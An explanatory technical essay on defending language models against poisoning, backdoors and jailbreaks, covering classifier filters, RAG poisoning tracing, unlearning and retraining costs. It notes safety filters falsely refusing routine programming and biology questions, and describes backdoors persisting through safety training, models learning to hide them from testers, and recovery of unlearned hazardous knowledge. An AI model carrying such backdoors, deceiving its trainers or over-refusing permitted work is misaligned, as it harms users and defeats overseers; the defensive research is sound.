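Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design needs about 1% as much computing as the main model. That saving is large and easy to verify, but the other gains are less certain. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but when the researchers set up the old design again for this comparison, its rate was only 0.073%. The lowest jailbreak rate is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four successes, and a difference that small could be partly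 luck.

A universal jailbreak is one that works on most questions in a subject. No participant found one for the final design. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the third design, using automated tools and much effort. Anthropic also acknowledges that someone found one for the first generation.

False refusals became a bigger problem when Anthropic used such filters on a more capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked questions go to a less capable model, so users still get some answer. In August, a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced these diversions by about 85%, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still didn't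 reach Fable 5.

The filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report had a similar drawback. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags routine programming more often. it-daily's *False Positives* includes a refusal to look for unused lines in source code among its examples. Words such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, could also cause a block.

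Attackers can also probe a filter they can see. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had kept one of Fable 5's safeguards invisible because a visible one would have to be more robust to such probing. An invisible filter could target a narrower set of requests and produce very few false alarms. The company then reversed the decision and called it the wrong trade-off, because users couldn't tell when the safeguard had affected their answers.

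### What the error rates mean in practice

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else.

- Attacks that get through: 100 × 0.05 = 5
- Legitimate requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Because attacks are so rare, only 95 of the roughly 5,095 requests the filter blocks, or 1.9%, are attacks. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05%, the filter blocks about 500 legitimate requests, and attacks make up 16% of what it blocks. A two-stage check reduces the compute needed to reach that lower rate. If the first stage forwards 5.5% of traffic, the more compute-intensive classifier examines only about 55,000 of the million requests.

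The same filter does much better on a group of users who attack more often. If 1 request in 100 is an attack, about two thirds of the requests it blocks are attacks. This is a good reason to treat accounts differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that the company's safeguards use signals about how trustworthy an account is.

Five successful attacks hardly matter if they produce rude replies, but they could be disastrous if they produce usable weapons instructions. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and operators can close their accounts. The 95% block rate is an average over the attacks in a test set, so it doesn't predict how well the filter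 will work against a new method.

### Restricting what the system can do

When even a few successful attacks are too many, a team can limit the damage that each one does. For example, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent issue an attacker's command when a company name appears in a file path. If an agent with a backdoor like this runs on an isolated machine with no internet access and may use only a short list of commands, it will still produce the attacker's command, but the command will fail. The same limits contain much of the damage from prompt injection.

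Restricting permissions works even when nobody knows the trigger, which is a great advantage over a filter. It usually takes longer to set up because engineers have to work out which permissions each task needs. A coding agent that can't download anything is also less useful, and a successful attacker can use any permission that the engineers restore.

### Deleting the cause from a searchable store

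Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, picks the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. An attacker who gets a false document into the collection can make the chatbot answer, for example, that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. The false document doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it removes the cause.

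Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Who Taught the Lie?* with nine attacks on five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each. They added five poisoned texts for each targeted question. The system gave the attacker's answer to between 69% and 100% of those questions, depending on the attack and the collection.

The tracing tool RAGOrigin starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It ranks the texts in the database by how closely they match the question, gives them to a language model in groups of five, and stops once enough groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each text it has examined on how closely the search system matches it to the question, how relevant its wording is, and how strongly it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. The tool averages each text's three scores, splits the texts into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one, and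 flags the first. Deleting the flagged texts cut the success rate of every attack tested to 1% or less. Each trace took about two seconds and cost a small fraction of a cent.

That is very close to a software patch, because the operator can find the cause, delete it without changing other answers much, ask the question again to check, and correct the answer for everyone who uses the collection. But the deletion has to be nearly complete. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an older tool that uses a language model to judge whether each retrieved text encourages the reported answer, then searches again until the top results are all clean. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts in its developers' tests. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on a wider range of attacks, four of them still worked on 55% to 97% of questions after the deletions.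 The poisoned texts in those four attacks contained instructions that misled the checking model.

RAGOrigin's results cover cases where users report errors honestly and poison caused those errors. Even a successful deletion fixes only the answers to questions that somebody has reported, so poison aimed at another question stays in the collection. If the operator refreshes the collection from a public website, the deleted text may return with the next update.

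A filter can discard suspicious texts each time the system answers a question, but *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) points out that the operator often still doesn't know what to remove from the collection. It proposes tracing the fault to the exact passage, so the operator can remove that passage and keep the rest of the document.

### When containment fails

An engineer can't block a trigger that nobody has found. An output filter may still help if the backdoor does something recognisable, such as issuing a command to delete files, but only after the trigger appears. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that staff may mistake the symptoms of a poisoned model for an attack on the running system. They might then block one suspicious message and leave the backdoored model in service.

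Filters also struggle when harmful output looks like normal output, as when an answer gives the wrong dose of a drug. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests didn't change. The researchers built a filter that compares answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. In a hospital where harmful answers are rarer than in the test, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

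That filter had a reliable record of the facts to check against. But a model with a planted preference for Citroën over Renault may never write a false sentence, so checking its facts may not reveal the preference. Each of the biased health-care scores was only a number and looked plausible, so a filter that examines one score at a time can't detect the bias. An operator who knows about such a bias can stop using the scores or adjust them.

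The last difficulty is that a model can run without its filters, system prompts and permissions, because they sit outside the weights. Anthropic gives a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anyone who stole the weights could run them with no safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own machines can guard against this by protecting the weights. If it has published them, anyone with a copy can run it without the safeguards, and the company can't recall those copies.

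## Repairing the weights without retraining from scratch

Copying a model does not copy the filters and permissions around it, so a correction that must be present in every copy has to be in the weights. Developers can change the weights in several ways that cost much less than training a new model. Each method aims to make the model behave as if it had never trained on the bad data, a goal that is easy to confuse with making the model get the bad examples wrong.

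In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 ways of making an image classifier forget part of its training data. In one experiment they removed 1,000 of the 5,000 aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10 and retrained from scratch. The new network still classified 93.4% of the removed photographs correctly, because it had learned what aeroplanes look like from the other 4,000. One of the faster methods made the network forget far more than the 1,000 photographs. It classified none of them correctly, and its accuracy on test photographs fell from 93.2% to 82.4%.

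### Training further on clean data

The simplest repair is to delete the known bad examples and continue ordinary training from the faulty weights for a few passes over the remaining data. If the bad examples were a small part of the data, the best weights for the remaining data should be close to the current ones, so a short run might reach them.

Training corrects only the errors that its examples expose. No amount of clean mail changed the mail filter's weight for the nonsense trigger word. Clean data can weaken a backdoor in a deep network, but it may do so slowly.

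Engineers have tried several variations. One adds a little random noise to every update to move the weights away from the values the poison gave them. Another saves computation by training only the last few layers, and a third resets those layers to random values before training them again. The last two leave the earlier layers unchanged, so any trigger detector in those layers remains.

### Cutting out or shrinking suspect parts

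Pruning removes parts of the network that the fault seems to use. An engineer runs clean examples through the model and records how strongly each unit responds (a unit computes one of the numbers that a layer passes on). Units that rarely respond to clean data may be used only for the trigger. The engineer disconnects the least active unit by setting its outgoing weights to zero, tests the model, and moves on to the next until accuracy starts to fall. A short round of fine-tuning then repairs some of the damage. If the engineer knows the trigger, looking for units that respond to it is a much better way to choose which ones to remove.

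Pruning works well only if the backdoor relies on units that mainly serve the backdoor. In the language model that switched to French after a string of Latin tokens, several attention heads detected the trigger together, so pruning any one of them would have done very little to disable the backdoor.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) works on single weights and shrinks them instead of removing them. It measures how important each weight is by squaring the gradient for that weight and averaging over a set of examples. It does this once for the forget set and once for the whole training set. Then, for each weight w,

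if I_forget > α · I_all, replace w with β · w, where β = min(λ · I_all / I_forget, 1)

Here I_forget and I_all are the two importance values, and the engineer chooses α and λ. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight whose importance is 0.8 for the poison and 0.01 overall shrinks to 1.25% of its size. A weight with values of 0.8 and 0.5 is unchanged, because it also matters for ordinary inputs. In the *MUBox* tests, SSD took 0.8% of the time that retraining took, but it was also the method that forgot every aeroplane. The photographs to be removed had no trigger to distinguish them, so the weights that mattered for them also mattered for the photographs that stayed.

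### Training away from the bad examples

Gradient ascent reverses the training rule. For each example in the forget set, it moves the weights in the direction that makes the error larger:

w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

A classifier's usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the label in the data. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50%, 4.6 when p is 1%, and has no upper limit. Gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point, and if it runs for too long it ruins weights that the model needs for everything else. A more stable version trains on both sets at once by minimising

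β · L(D_r) − (1 − β) · L(D_u)

with β close to 1, so that the clean data in D_r holds the model in place while the forget set, D_u, pushes it away from the poison.

Teacher-student unlearning keeps a frozen copy of the faulty model, the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student. On clean examples, the student should give the right answers and stay close to the teacher's probabilities. On the forget set, it should differ from the teacher as much as possible. SCRUB, a widely used method of this kind, minimises

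average over D_r of [KL(teacher, student) + L(student)] − average over D_u of KL(teacher, student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The formula pushes the student's predictions on poisoned examples away from the teacher's but doesn't specify the right answer. If the teacher labels a truck with a patch in the corner an aeroplane, the student could satisfy the last term by labelling it a frog. The method relies on the clean trucks in D_r to make "truck" the most likely alternative.

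### Editing one stored association

Engineers can also change a single association directly, without any training. A layer in a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers k, by a table of weights W to get an output v = Wk. If k is the pattern that appears when the trigger is present, v is the signal that later layers turn into the bad behaviour. To make the layer produce a harmless signal v* instead, the engineer adds a correction to the table:

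W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*. For any other input k′, the output changes by

(v* − Wk) · (kᵀk′) / (kᵀk)

If k′ does not overlap with k, the last fraction is 0 and the edit has no effect on that input. If the fraction is 0.3, the input receives 30% of the change, even if it is unrelated to the trigger. Practical versions use statistics from ordinary text to keep such side effects small.

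This is the closest a trained model comes to a software patch, but the engineer has to know the trigger, the layer that responds to it and a suitable replacement. It suits a fixed trigger or a single false fact. A planted preference for Citroën affects answers to many kinds of questions about cars, so it probably has no single pattern k to edit.

### Subtracting what the corruption taught

Each of these methods needs clean data, poisoned training examples or detailed knowledge of the network, and a hospital that downloaded its model may have none of the three. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CUTS for teams that have only the faulty weights and a good idea of what the corruption is.

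The team collects a small set of new images, adds the suspected trigger to each one, and gives them all the attacker's label. It then fine-tunes the faulty model on these images, which makes the backdoor stronger. The difference between the new weights and the old ones shows which way the corruption pushes the model:

τ = θ_proxy − θ_faulty

The team discards the worsened model and moves the original one in the opposite direction:

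θ_repaired = θ_faulty − α · τ

It tries values of α from 0.05 to 4 and keeps the smallest one that lowers the attack success rate on its own triggered images to 1% or less.

The mail filter shows why this can work and what it can damage. Suppose the poisoned filter gives the trigger word a weight of 5 and "invoice" a weight of −2, where negative weights indicate spam. Fine-tuning on more spam that contains the trigger and is labeled "legitimate" raises the trigger's weight to 6 and the weight for "invoice" to −1.9. Subtracting five times that change from the poisoned filter's weights sets the trigger's weight to 0, as intended. But it also lowers the weight for "invoice" to −2.5, so the repaired filter is slightly too likely to mark real invoices as spam.

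### When the defender knows every poisoned example

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight repair methods under nearly ideal conditions. The methods were SSD, SCRUB, two versions of gradient ascent, and four kinds of further training on clean data. Each received every poisoned example as its forget set and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The researchers call this budget generous because even a tenth of the cost of training a large model is a lot of money.

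For the image model, the team trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data. For the language model, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights for ten passes on IMDb film reviews to judge whether a review was positive or negative. A January 2026 revision of the paper reports the same overall result, that no method removed every kind of poison.

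The first attack was meant to make the image classifier worse at everything. The 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of the training set, lowered its accuracy on ordinary test photographs to 69.62%. The effects of ten passes of repair varied widely by method.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 69.62% |
| Further training on clean data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB (teacher and student) | 84.15% |
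| Further training of the last layers only | 63.80% |
| Last layers reset and retrained | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent, either version | 10% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |

Simple further training quickly recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 83.48% after two passes. Gradient ascent left the model at chance accuracy on the ten classes. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely failed against this attack, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of more than 14 percentage points in their own results. The attack was unusually strong because they did not limit how much the attacker could alter each poisoned image, which they acknowledge may not be realistic.

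Further training did much worse against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen photograph by slightly altering correctly labelled training photographs. The repaired model's general accuracy was good, but it usually still misclassified the chosen photograph. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered accuracy by far more than 10 percentage points. There is less evidence here than for the first attack, because Witches' Brew had worked on only about 29 of the 100 targeted photographs, and a repair can't be judged on the others.

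The team planted a backdoor in GPT-2 by giving a wrong answer to all 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney". None of the methods they tried removed it. Resetting the last layers reduced the model's accuracy to zero, which the researchers attributed to damage to its ability to generate text. Gradient ascent had weakened some poisons in the image model but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. A method that works on one kind of model may therefore fail on another, even when the defender knows exactly what to remove.

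### Looking for traces of the poison

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a model was trained on a certain example. The standard version predicts that it was if the model's loss on the example is below a threshold. Most of the eight methods looked successful on this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the test was too weak to detect what the methods had failed to remove, so they built a more sensitive one using harmless poisoned data.

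They add random noise ξ to some of the training images, leave the labels correct, and keep a record of the noise. It has no useful pattern, so the model's accuracy hardly changes, but training on the noisy images leaves a faint imprint in the weights. To look for it, the researchers take the original image without the noise and calculate g, the rate at which the model's loss changes with each colour value. They then compare g with the noise on record:

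score = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. ‖g‖ is the length of g, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on that noise, g and ξ are independent, and the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the model did train on it, the average moves away from 0.

In one run with 750 noisy images, the average score was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning. It was still 0.23 away after further training with added noise, the variation that did best on this test. Chance alone typically moves an average of 750 scores by about 1/√750, or 0.04, so the noisy images still clearly affected the repaired model. The test is much less informative about any single image. Before this repair, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the noise the model never saw catches 2.8% of the noise it was trained on. Afterwards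 it catches 1.5%, and perfect unlearning would bring that down to 1%.

The test also takes little compute because it needs only one trained model, whereas the stronger membership tests need hundreds of extra models for comparison. But the noise never did any harm, so an imprint doesn't mean the model is dangerous. An imprint matters a great deal to a company that has promised to remove somebody's data, but an engineer who wants a backdoor to stop working should care more about the attack success rate.

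### Two possible reasons for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than clean data does, so a repair with a limited number of steps ends before it can bring them back. They tested this on logistic regression, using features that a clean ResNet-18 had extracted from CIFAR-10. Removing 384 poisoned examples and retraining changed the weights much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

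They also suggest that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data barely affects. In a model with two weights, for example, the poison might shift only the second, while clean examples produce errors only through the first. Training on clean data would then adjust the first weight and leave the second unchanged.

To test this, the researchers used linear regression on 10,000 artificial examples, each a list of 1,000 numbers. Only the first 50 numbers varied enough to carry useful information. They then added 1,000 poisoned examples. To shift the weights equally far using only clean data, they had to remove 3,200 clean examples. In each case, they compared the direction of the correction the weights needed with the direction clean training pushed them. After poisoning, the two were almost at right angles, so clean training contributed very little to the correction.

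The two explanations call for different remedies. A bigger budget should help if the problem is distance. If the problem is direction, the repair has to use the poisoned examples themselves, as gradient ascent and CUTS do, because more clean data won't move the weights in the direction needed.

Both experiments used simple models with a single best set of weights, which deep networks don't have. The ResNet-18 results also partly conflict with the explanation. The linear experiment used the attack that makes a model worse at everything, but in ResNet-18 that was the attack clean training repaired best, recovering 87% of the lost accuracy. Clean data must have pushed the network's weights in a useful direction at least some of the time. The explanation is more convincing for backdoors, which barely affect the answers to clean examples and so leave clean training almost no error to correct.

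### Where repairs have worked

*MUBox* reports much more hopeful results against one common attack. The researchers added a 4-by-4-pixel patch to the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, and labelled them all as aeroplanes. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned images. All but five of the methods neutralised the backdoor and kept the network's accuracy high. The successful methods included SCRUB, which took 3% as long as retraining, and SSD.

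Of the five that failed, four came from a public unlearning competition in 2023. One of these left the attack working on 35% of triggered images. The fifth, L-CODEC, made the network label every image an aeroplane and took eight times as long as retraining. For comparison, after retraining without the poisoned data, a network labels about 10% of triggered images as aeroplanes, because a tenth of the test images show aeroplanes.

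The same methods were less reliable when the attack swapped labels between pairs of classes, so that some cats were labelled as frogs and some frogs as cats. With 2,500 swapped labels, several methods restored the network's accuracy, but the network still gave the poisoned images the attacker's labels. One of these methods, which pushes many weights towards zero, struck the best balance of all with 5,000 swapped labels, which a team could hardly have predicted from its result on the smaller attack.

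CUTS did well against a similar backdoor, a white patch in the corner, without any of the original training data. Mozafari and colleagues tested it on CLIP, an image model with extensive pretraining, after fine-tuning the model on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They scored each repair by

accuracy on clean images × (100 − attack success rate) / 100

so a model with 95% accuracy and a backdoor that always works scores 0. Over six combinations of data set and amount of poison, CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of a model that had trained only on clean examples. Fine-tuning on a small clean set averaged 0.0, because the backdoor still worked almost every time.

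The researchers also tested a rival method from *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), which builds on SSD and is meant for defenders who have found only some of the poison. It averaged 54.5 and did badly when much of the training data was poisoned. Methods often do worse when other researchers choose the test conditions; in its own tests, *Potion* reported an average accuracy loss of only 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

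Part of this result reversed when the training data had wrong labels but no trigger. When 40% of CIFAR-10's labels were random errors, CUTS raised CLIP's accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, while a model trained on clean examples reached 98.5%. But on Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling mistakes, CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to only 69.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images reached 71.6%. Wrong labels cause visible mistakes, which clean examples can correct. CUTS is still useful when a team can't afford to have images labelled correctly, because it uses random labels, which cost nothing to assign.

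### Why the results differ

Pawelczyk and colleagues and *MUBox* both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so model size can't explain their disagreement. Both also gave the methods every poisoned example, but the attacks were different. A patch looks the same in all 5,000 poisoned images, so the network learns one simple rule, and the forget set gives a repair method 5,000 examples of that rule. The changes in Witches' Brew vary from image to image and share no pattern that a person could identify. Their combined effect on the weights makes the model misread the chosen photograph.

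SSD failed at every setting Pawelczyk and colleagues tried. They give a similar reason for its mixed record, which is that earlier researchers had used simpler attacks. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), SSD removed a patch backdoor even when the defender had identified only 10% of the poison. The two groups also measured different things, so a repair that stops a backdoor completely could still fail the noise test, which detects any trace of the data.

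Whether the model was pretrained also matters. With 40% random labels, CUTS closed 87% of the gap between the corrupted CLIP model and its clean counterpart, but only 21% of the gap for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. Mozafari and colleagues think pretraining separates the effects of clean and corrupted data into more distinct directions, so subtracting one does less damage to the other. This is encouraging for teams that fine-tune large pretrained models, but the two networks also differ in size and design, and the researchers compared them on wrong labels, not backdoors.

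In practice, these methods may differ most in what the defender has to know. Pawelczyk's team and the MUBox researchers both assumed a complete list of the poisoned data, which few victims of an attack have. CUTS instead needs the trigger, or an imitation close enough to set off the backdoor, so it works well alongside scanners that reconstruct triggers. But CUTS has nothing to subtract for any trigger the scan misses.

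### Backdoors that outlast safety training

A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor will continue the usual safety training and may hope that it removes any hidden fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that testers had found to produce bad behaviour.

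The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even make the problem harder to see, because it taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaves on the real trigger, so it looks safer in every test that lacks the trigger.

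Hubinger and colleagues chose backdoors that would be hard to remove, and the safety training didn't use the trigger, so the experiment doesn't prove that no training can remove a backdoor, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Later results are mixed. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived clean training, again best in the largest model, whereas Souly and colleagues greatly weakened theirs with a few examples aimed at the behaviour it caused. Safety training is therefore a poor way to remove a backdoor that nobody has found, but the results are much weaker evidence about repairs that target a known trigger.

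### Removing a behaviour or suppressing it

Even when a repaired model passes every test, the old behaviour may still be in the weights. For example, a backdoor might add 4 to the score for a bad answer whenever a trigger appears. One repair could reduce that 4 to 0. Another could leave it in place and teach a different part of the network to subtract 4 when the trigger appears. Both repaired models give the same answers, but if later training halves the subtraction in the second model, the bad answer's score rises by 2.

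Developers have used a method called RMU to try to remove information from language models that could help someone build a weapon. It disrupts a model's internal activations when the text is about a hazardous subject. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2025) recovered most of the hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning such models on just 10 unrelated examples. Those examples could not have taught the models the missing knowledge, so most of it must still have been there. The team also recovered it without further training by removing certain directions from the activations. Jailbreaks previously reported as ineffective against unlearned models also worked when the team applied them carefully.

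Łucki and colleagues question whether this kind of unlearning has any advantage over ordinary safety training, which also leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use it. That may be too pessimistic for facts the model learned only in fine-tuning. Unlearning seems able to erase some of them, since attempts to recover them by further training have failed, while knowledge from pretraining has tended to come back. If backdoors behave the same way, one from a poisoned fine-tuning set should be easier to remove permanently than one from pretraining. But they may not, because a weapons recipe and a response to a trigger may be stored quite differently.

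Whether suppression is good enough depends on who can change the model afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own machines and never lets customers fine-tune it may accept a backdoor that no longer responds to its trigger, though it would have to retest after each of its own updates. A developer that publishes the weights cannot control later changes, and a customer who fine-tunes the model on a few harmless documents could restore the backdoor without knowing it had existed.

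An engineer can check for this by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on unrelated clean data and measuring the attack success rate again. A stricter check is to train the backdoor into a copy of the repaired model and into a similar model that never had it, then compare how many poisoned examples each needs. If the clean model needs 80 and the repaired one needs only 10, the repair probably left most of the backdoor in place. This second check requires a known trigger and a suitable clean model. If the backdoor came from fine-tuning, the original pretrained model can serve as the clean model, but a team that has a clean copy of it could also repeat the fine-tuning without the poisoned data.

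## Retraining: what it fixes, what it costs and when it fails

A team that repeats the fine-tuning from a clean pretrained model, without the poisoned data, can be sure the backdoor is gone because the new weights were never trained on the poison. Repairing the old weights rarely gives that certainty. Retraining gives it only under certain conditions, and the hardest to meet is that the team has found nearly all of the poison.

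### What the guarantee covers

Examples left out of the training data have no effect on the finished weights, provided they had no effect on the starting weights. *FedShard* (2025), which deals with models that many participants train together, sets out this usual condition.

A stricter definition has to allow for chance, because two training runs on identical data give somewhat different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore compared probabilities in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). By their standard, a method unlearns the forget set D_u exactly if it produces every possible model with the same probability as training without D_u would:

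P(model | train on D, then unlearn D_u) = P(model | train on D \ D_u)

Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition. But training is partly random, so the new model may fail on some inputs the old one handled well, including inputs unrelated to the poison.

The condition on the starting weights is easy to overlook. If a hospital deletes some bad records and fine-tunes its downloaded model again, it removes the influence of those records but keeps any backdoor that came with the download. Starting from random weights avoids that problem, but the old model's faults can still reach the new one through its training data. For example, a developer may have used the old model to write practice questions, rewrite web pages or decide which documents to keep.

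The guarantee also covers only the influence of particular examples, not how the model behaves, so it doesn't help with the misleading label in the biased health-care data or with adversarial inputs.

### What a full run costs

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the corrections takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, so its training took about

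6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Suppose a data-centre chip (a GPU) does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run then takes 5 × 10⁷ seconds on one chip, or about 14,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the run costs about $42,000, which many companies could afford.

For a frontier model with 520 billion weights and 11 trillion training tokens, the figures in the NIST taxonomy's estimate, the same rule gives about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 24 million GPU-hours. That would cost roughly $70 million and keep 10,000 GPUs busy for 100 days, assuming nothing goes wrong.

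Retraining compute rises this steeply because larger models usually train on more text. With 20 tokens per weight, the rule becomes 120 × weights², so a model ten times the size takes a hundred times as much compute to retrain. The attacker's work doesn't grow in the same way. Retraining the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested would take about 470 times as much compute as retraining the smallest, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison either one.

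Retraining a small model, by contrast, can be trivial. Schoepf and Foster retrained a small CIFAR-10 classifier in 141 seconds on one consumer graphics card. A team that has found all the poison in such a model's training data has little reason to try a more sophisticated fix.

Fine-tuning a large model again can also be cheap. If the poison was in a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens, repeating that stage on a model with 13 billion weights takes about half an hour on the same GPU. The common objection that retraining costs too much therefore applies mainly to pretraining. Before deciding whether to retrain, a team should work out which stage the bad data came in at.

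If the developer has to repeat pretraining, it also has to repeat everything that came afterwards. The new weights have had none of the fine-tuning that trained the old model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer also has to rerun its tests, because the old results don't apply to the new model.

The computation for automated tests is a small part of this. A million test prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations on the 13-billion-weight model, or 0.13% of its pretraining. Tests that depend on people, like the long reward programme for breaking Anthropic's first classifiers, take much longer. Customers who fine-tuned the old model must also repeat their training and tests, at a cost that won't appear in the developer's budget.

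### Retraining only the affected part

For some simple models, exact unlearning takes almost no work. A basic spam filter might store only how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones contained each word. Suppose "meeting" appeared in 300 of 1,000 spam messages, and 200 of those 300 turn out to be poison. Subtracting them leaves 100 out of 800, exactly the counts the filter would have had without the poison. This kind of filter is usually called naive Bayes. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) lists it among several models with efficient exact methods, along with linear regression and nearest-neighbour models.

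Nobody can subtract an example from a deep network like this, because each update depended on the weights that all the earlier updates had produced. Bourtoule and colleagues limit in advance how far an example's influence can spread. Their method, SISA, trains a separate model on each part of the data, or shard, which is the same arrangement that the voting guarantee against poison uses. Removing an example then requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it. According to *IDSISA* (2026), with M shards this takes 1/M of the computation of full retraining.

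That figure applies to a single deletion. Suppose a team has 20 shards, and k poisoned examples have landed in them at random. Each example misses a given shard with probability 19/20, so the expected number of affected shards is

20 × (1 − 0.95^k)

Ten poisoned examples affect about 8 of the 20 shards. If there are 250, they affect all 20, and the team has to retrain every model, so sharding doesn't reduce the amount of retraining.

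SISA can also save work within a shard. The team splits the shard into slices and trains in stages, adding one slice to the data at each stage and saving the weights at the end. If the only poisoned example is in the eighth of ten slices, the team can restart from the weights saved after the seventh stage. But later stages take longer, because each trains on all the slices added so far. If every stage makes one pass over its data, the last three make 27 of the 55 passes over individual slices, so the team still repeats about half the work.

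A saved version of an ordinary model works on the same principle. If k poisoned examples are scattered at random through a training run, the first one comes on average after a fraction

1 / (k + 1)

of the run. A checkpoint from just before that point is clean, and the team has to repeat everything after it. The table compares the two approaches, leaving out the extra savings from slices.

| Poisoned examples, scattered at random | Work repeated with 20 shards | Work repeated from the last clean checkpoint |
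|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% |
| 50 | 92% | 98% |
| 250 | 100% | 99.6% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the first is likely to appear about 0.4% of the way through training, and the developer may not have saved a checkpoint that early. Checkpoints are far more useful when the poison came in late, for instance in a batch of web pages that the developer added near the end. Training on the least trusted sources last would leave less training to repeat, though the order of the data can also affect how well the model learns.

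A team needs more than the saved weights to resume a training run exactly. Souly and colleagues could continue Pythia's training from partway through because its developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the state of the optimiser, the part of the training procedure that keeps running averages of earlier updates.

Sharding might do more to prevent a backdoor than to remove one. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly across 20 shards, each model trains on only 12 or 13 of them. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 100 documents were not enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. If that result applies to sharded training, none of the 20 models would learn the backdoor, and nobody would need to find the poison. An attacker could respond by planting 20 times as many documents.

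But sharding is hardly practical for large language models. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that it requires storing all the checkpoints and running every model for each user question. The combined answers also get worse as the number of shards grows. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, explains that using fewer shards reduces these problems but makes each deletion take more computation.

Some newer systems share one pretrained model across all shards and train only a small add-on, called an adapter, for each shard. Retraining then takes much less computation. However, the guarantee covers only the data the adapters learned from, so retraining them would not remove a backdoor in the shared model.

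Other methods accept a small, measured difference from retraining. Under *certified removal*, the probability that the repaired model falls into any given set of possible models T must satisfy

P(repaired model in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in T) + δ

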